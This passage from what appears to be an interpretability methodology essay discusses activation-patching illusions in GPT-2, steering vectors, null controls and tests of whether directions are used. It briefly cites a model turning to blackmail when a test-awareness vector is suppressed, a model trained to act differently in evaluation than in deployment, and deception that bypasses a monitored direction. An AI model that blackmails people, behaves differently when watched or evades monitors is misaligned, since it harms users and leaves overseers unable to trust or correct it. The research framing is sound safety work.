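Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They searched one MLP layer for the direction that, when patched, best switched the model's preference between the names. Patching it reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on names, places and sentence templates that they hadn't used in the search. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%. When they patched the entire layer, the logit difference rose by 8%. If the layer normally carried this information,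 patching all of it should have reduced the logit difference at least as much as patching one direction.

This result would probably have looked highly significant against random directions, because the researchers had optimized the target but not the controls. A selection-matched null might have revealed the problem, because Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices.

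Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the check for ignored parts also flags the direction that carries the signal in the three-value network. Part of h₃ lies in directions that the output weights ignore, and without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They think real representations will often include variation that later layers ignore. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because the patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases.

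Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in the small network, where rotating the hidden values swaps the roles of the directions. They argue that a real transformer is different because such a rotation would have to mix separate components. They also regard a 46.7% shift from one layer as large, because several components usually contribute to a task. Still, the objection shows that the check alone can't settle the question. The failure of the whole-layer patch is harder to dismiss, unless the layer contains two representations that normally cancel each other out.

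The problem is probably less common for steering vectors, which usually act on the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues found that patching one direction in that stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% after they removed the part that doesn't affect the relevant later heads. Patching the whole stream reduced it by 123.6%. They also found no direction in the stream at that layer that leaves all later components unaffected, so the equivalent vectors that Venkatesh and Kurapath describe may often be only approximately equivalent.

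### When is a specific effect enough?

None of this may matter to someone who only wants to change a model's behavior. If two vectors have the same effect on every output, either will do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends a similar pragmatic view, that a good explanation is one that helps people predict and control a system. The paper still calls for null tests, because a method can look useful when it does no better than an irrelevant one.

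I think this reply works when researchers can observe whether the intervention succeeded, for example when removing a vector makes a model comply with harmful requests.

Calibration helps less when researchers use steering to infer something they can't observe. Suppose a model resorts to blackmail after researchers suppress a vector thought to represent its awareness of being tested, and they want to conclude that it would behave badly in real use. That conclusion depends on the vector representing awareness of testing, rather than some other concept whose suppression makes blackmail more likely. A calibrated effect on blackmail can't show which concept the vector represents.

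Reliable monitoring also depends on understanding how the model works. If developers monitor a direction for signs of deception but the model can deceive people without using it, a low reading is weak evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone.

### Evidence for representation and use

Outcome controls help show what a direction represents because each can rule out a rival concept. Luo and colleagues tested their anti-sycophancy vector on prompts in which the user was correct, and the results suggested that it made models contradict people in general. For a refusal vector, the most obvious rival is harm. A researcher could compare activations on harmless requests that the model refuses and harmful requests that it answers. If the direction represents refusal, activations along it should be higher for the refused requests.

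Held-out prompts show whether a label applies beyond the texts that suggested it. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, 118 of the 600 selected features had the label "send", a piece of the name "Townsend". That piece occurred 140 times in the labeling texts, all in one article, and never in the texts reserved for the removal test. New prompts are much less useful for showing that the model normally uses a direction, since the GPT-2 patch also worked on new names and templates.

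A second intervention gives better evidence about whether the model uses a feature or direction, especially if it could fail for a different reason. The same study activated features in places where they were normally silent. This helped the model predict the labeled token for 162 of the 183 features that removal had supported, and for 100 of the 222 that it hadn't. Those 100 features could have backups that take over when the original is removed. They could also be pathways that the model rarely uses, or the effect could be nonspecific, because this experiment had no matched controls. Removing a feature together with its suspected backup would help distinguish these explanations. For a direction inside a component, patching the whole component is a useful second test.

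Researchers can measure how often such tests go wrong only in systems whose mechanism they already know. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* did this with 24 simulated physical systems, each with a known simplified description. One test checked whether the future values of a description's variables could be predicted from their current values. Of 72 empty or wrong descriptions, 47 passed, including one that set every variable to zero, which made its future values perfectly predictable. When the researchers also required a description to preserve certain measurable quantities, all 24 correct descriptions passed and none of the 72 others did.

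The language model trained to add type hints during evaluation comes close to such a test, because its developers knew how it should behave when it classified its context as deployment. But they trained the behavior without specifying which internal pathway would produce it. In a stricter experiment, researchers would build a known refusal pathway into a small model, along with a dormant one that could also produce refusals. They could then count how often a calibrated test, with and without the additional evidence, identifies the pathway the model uses.
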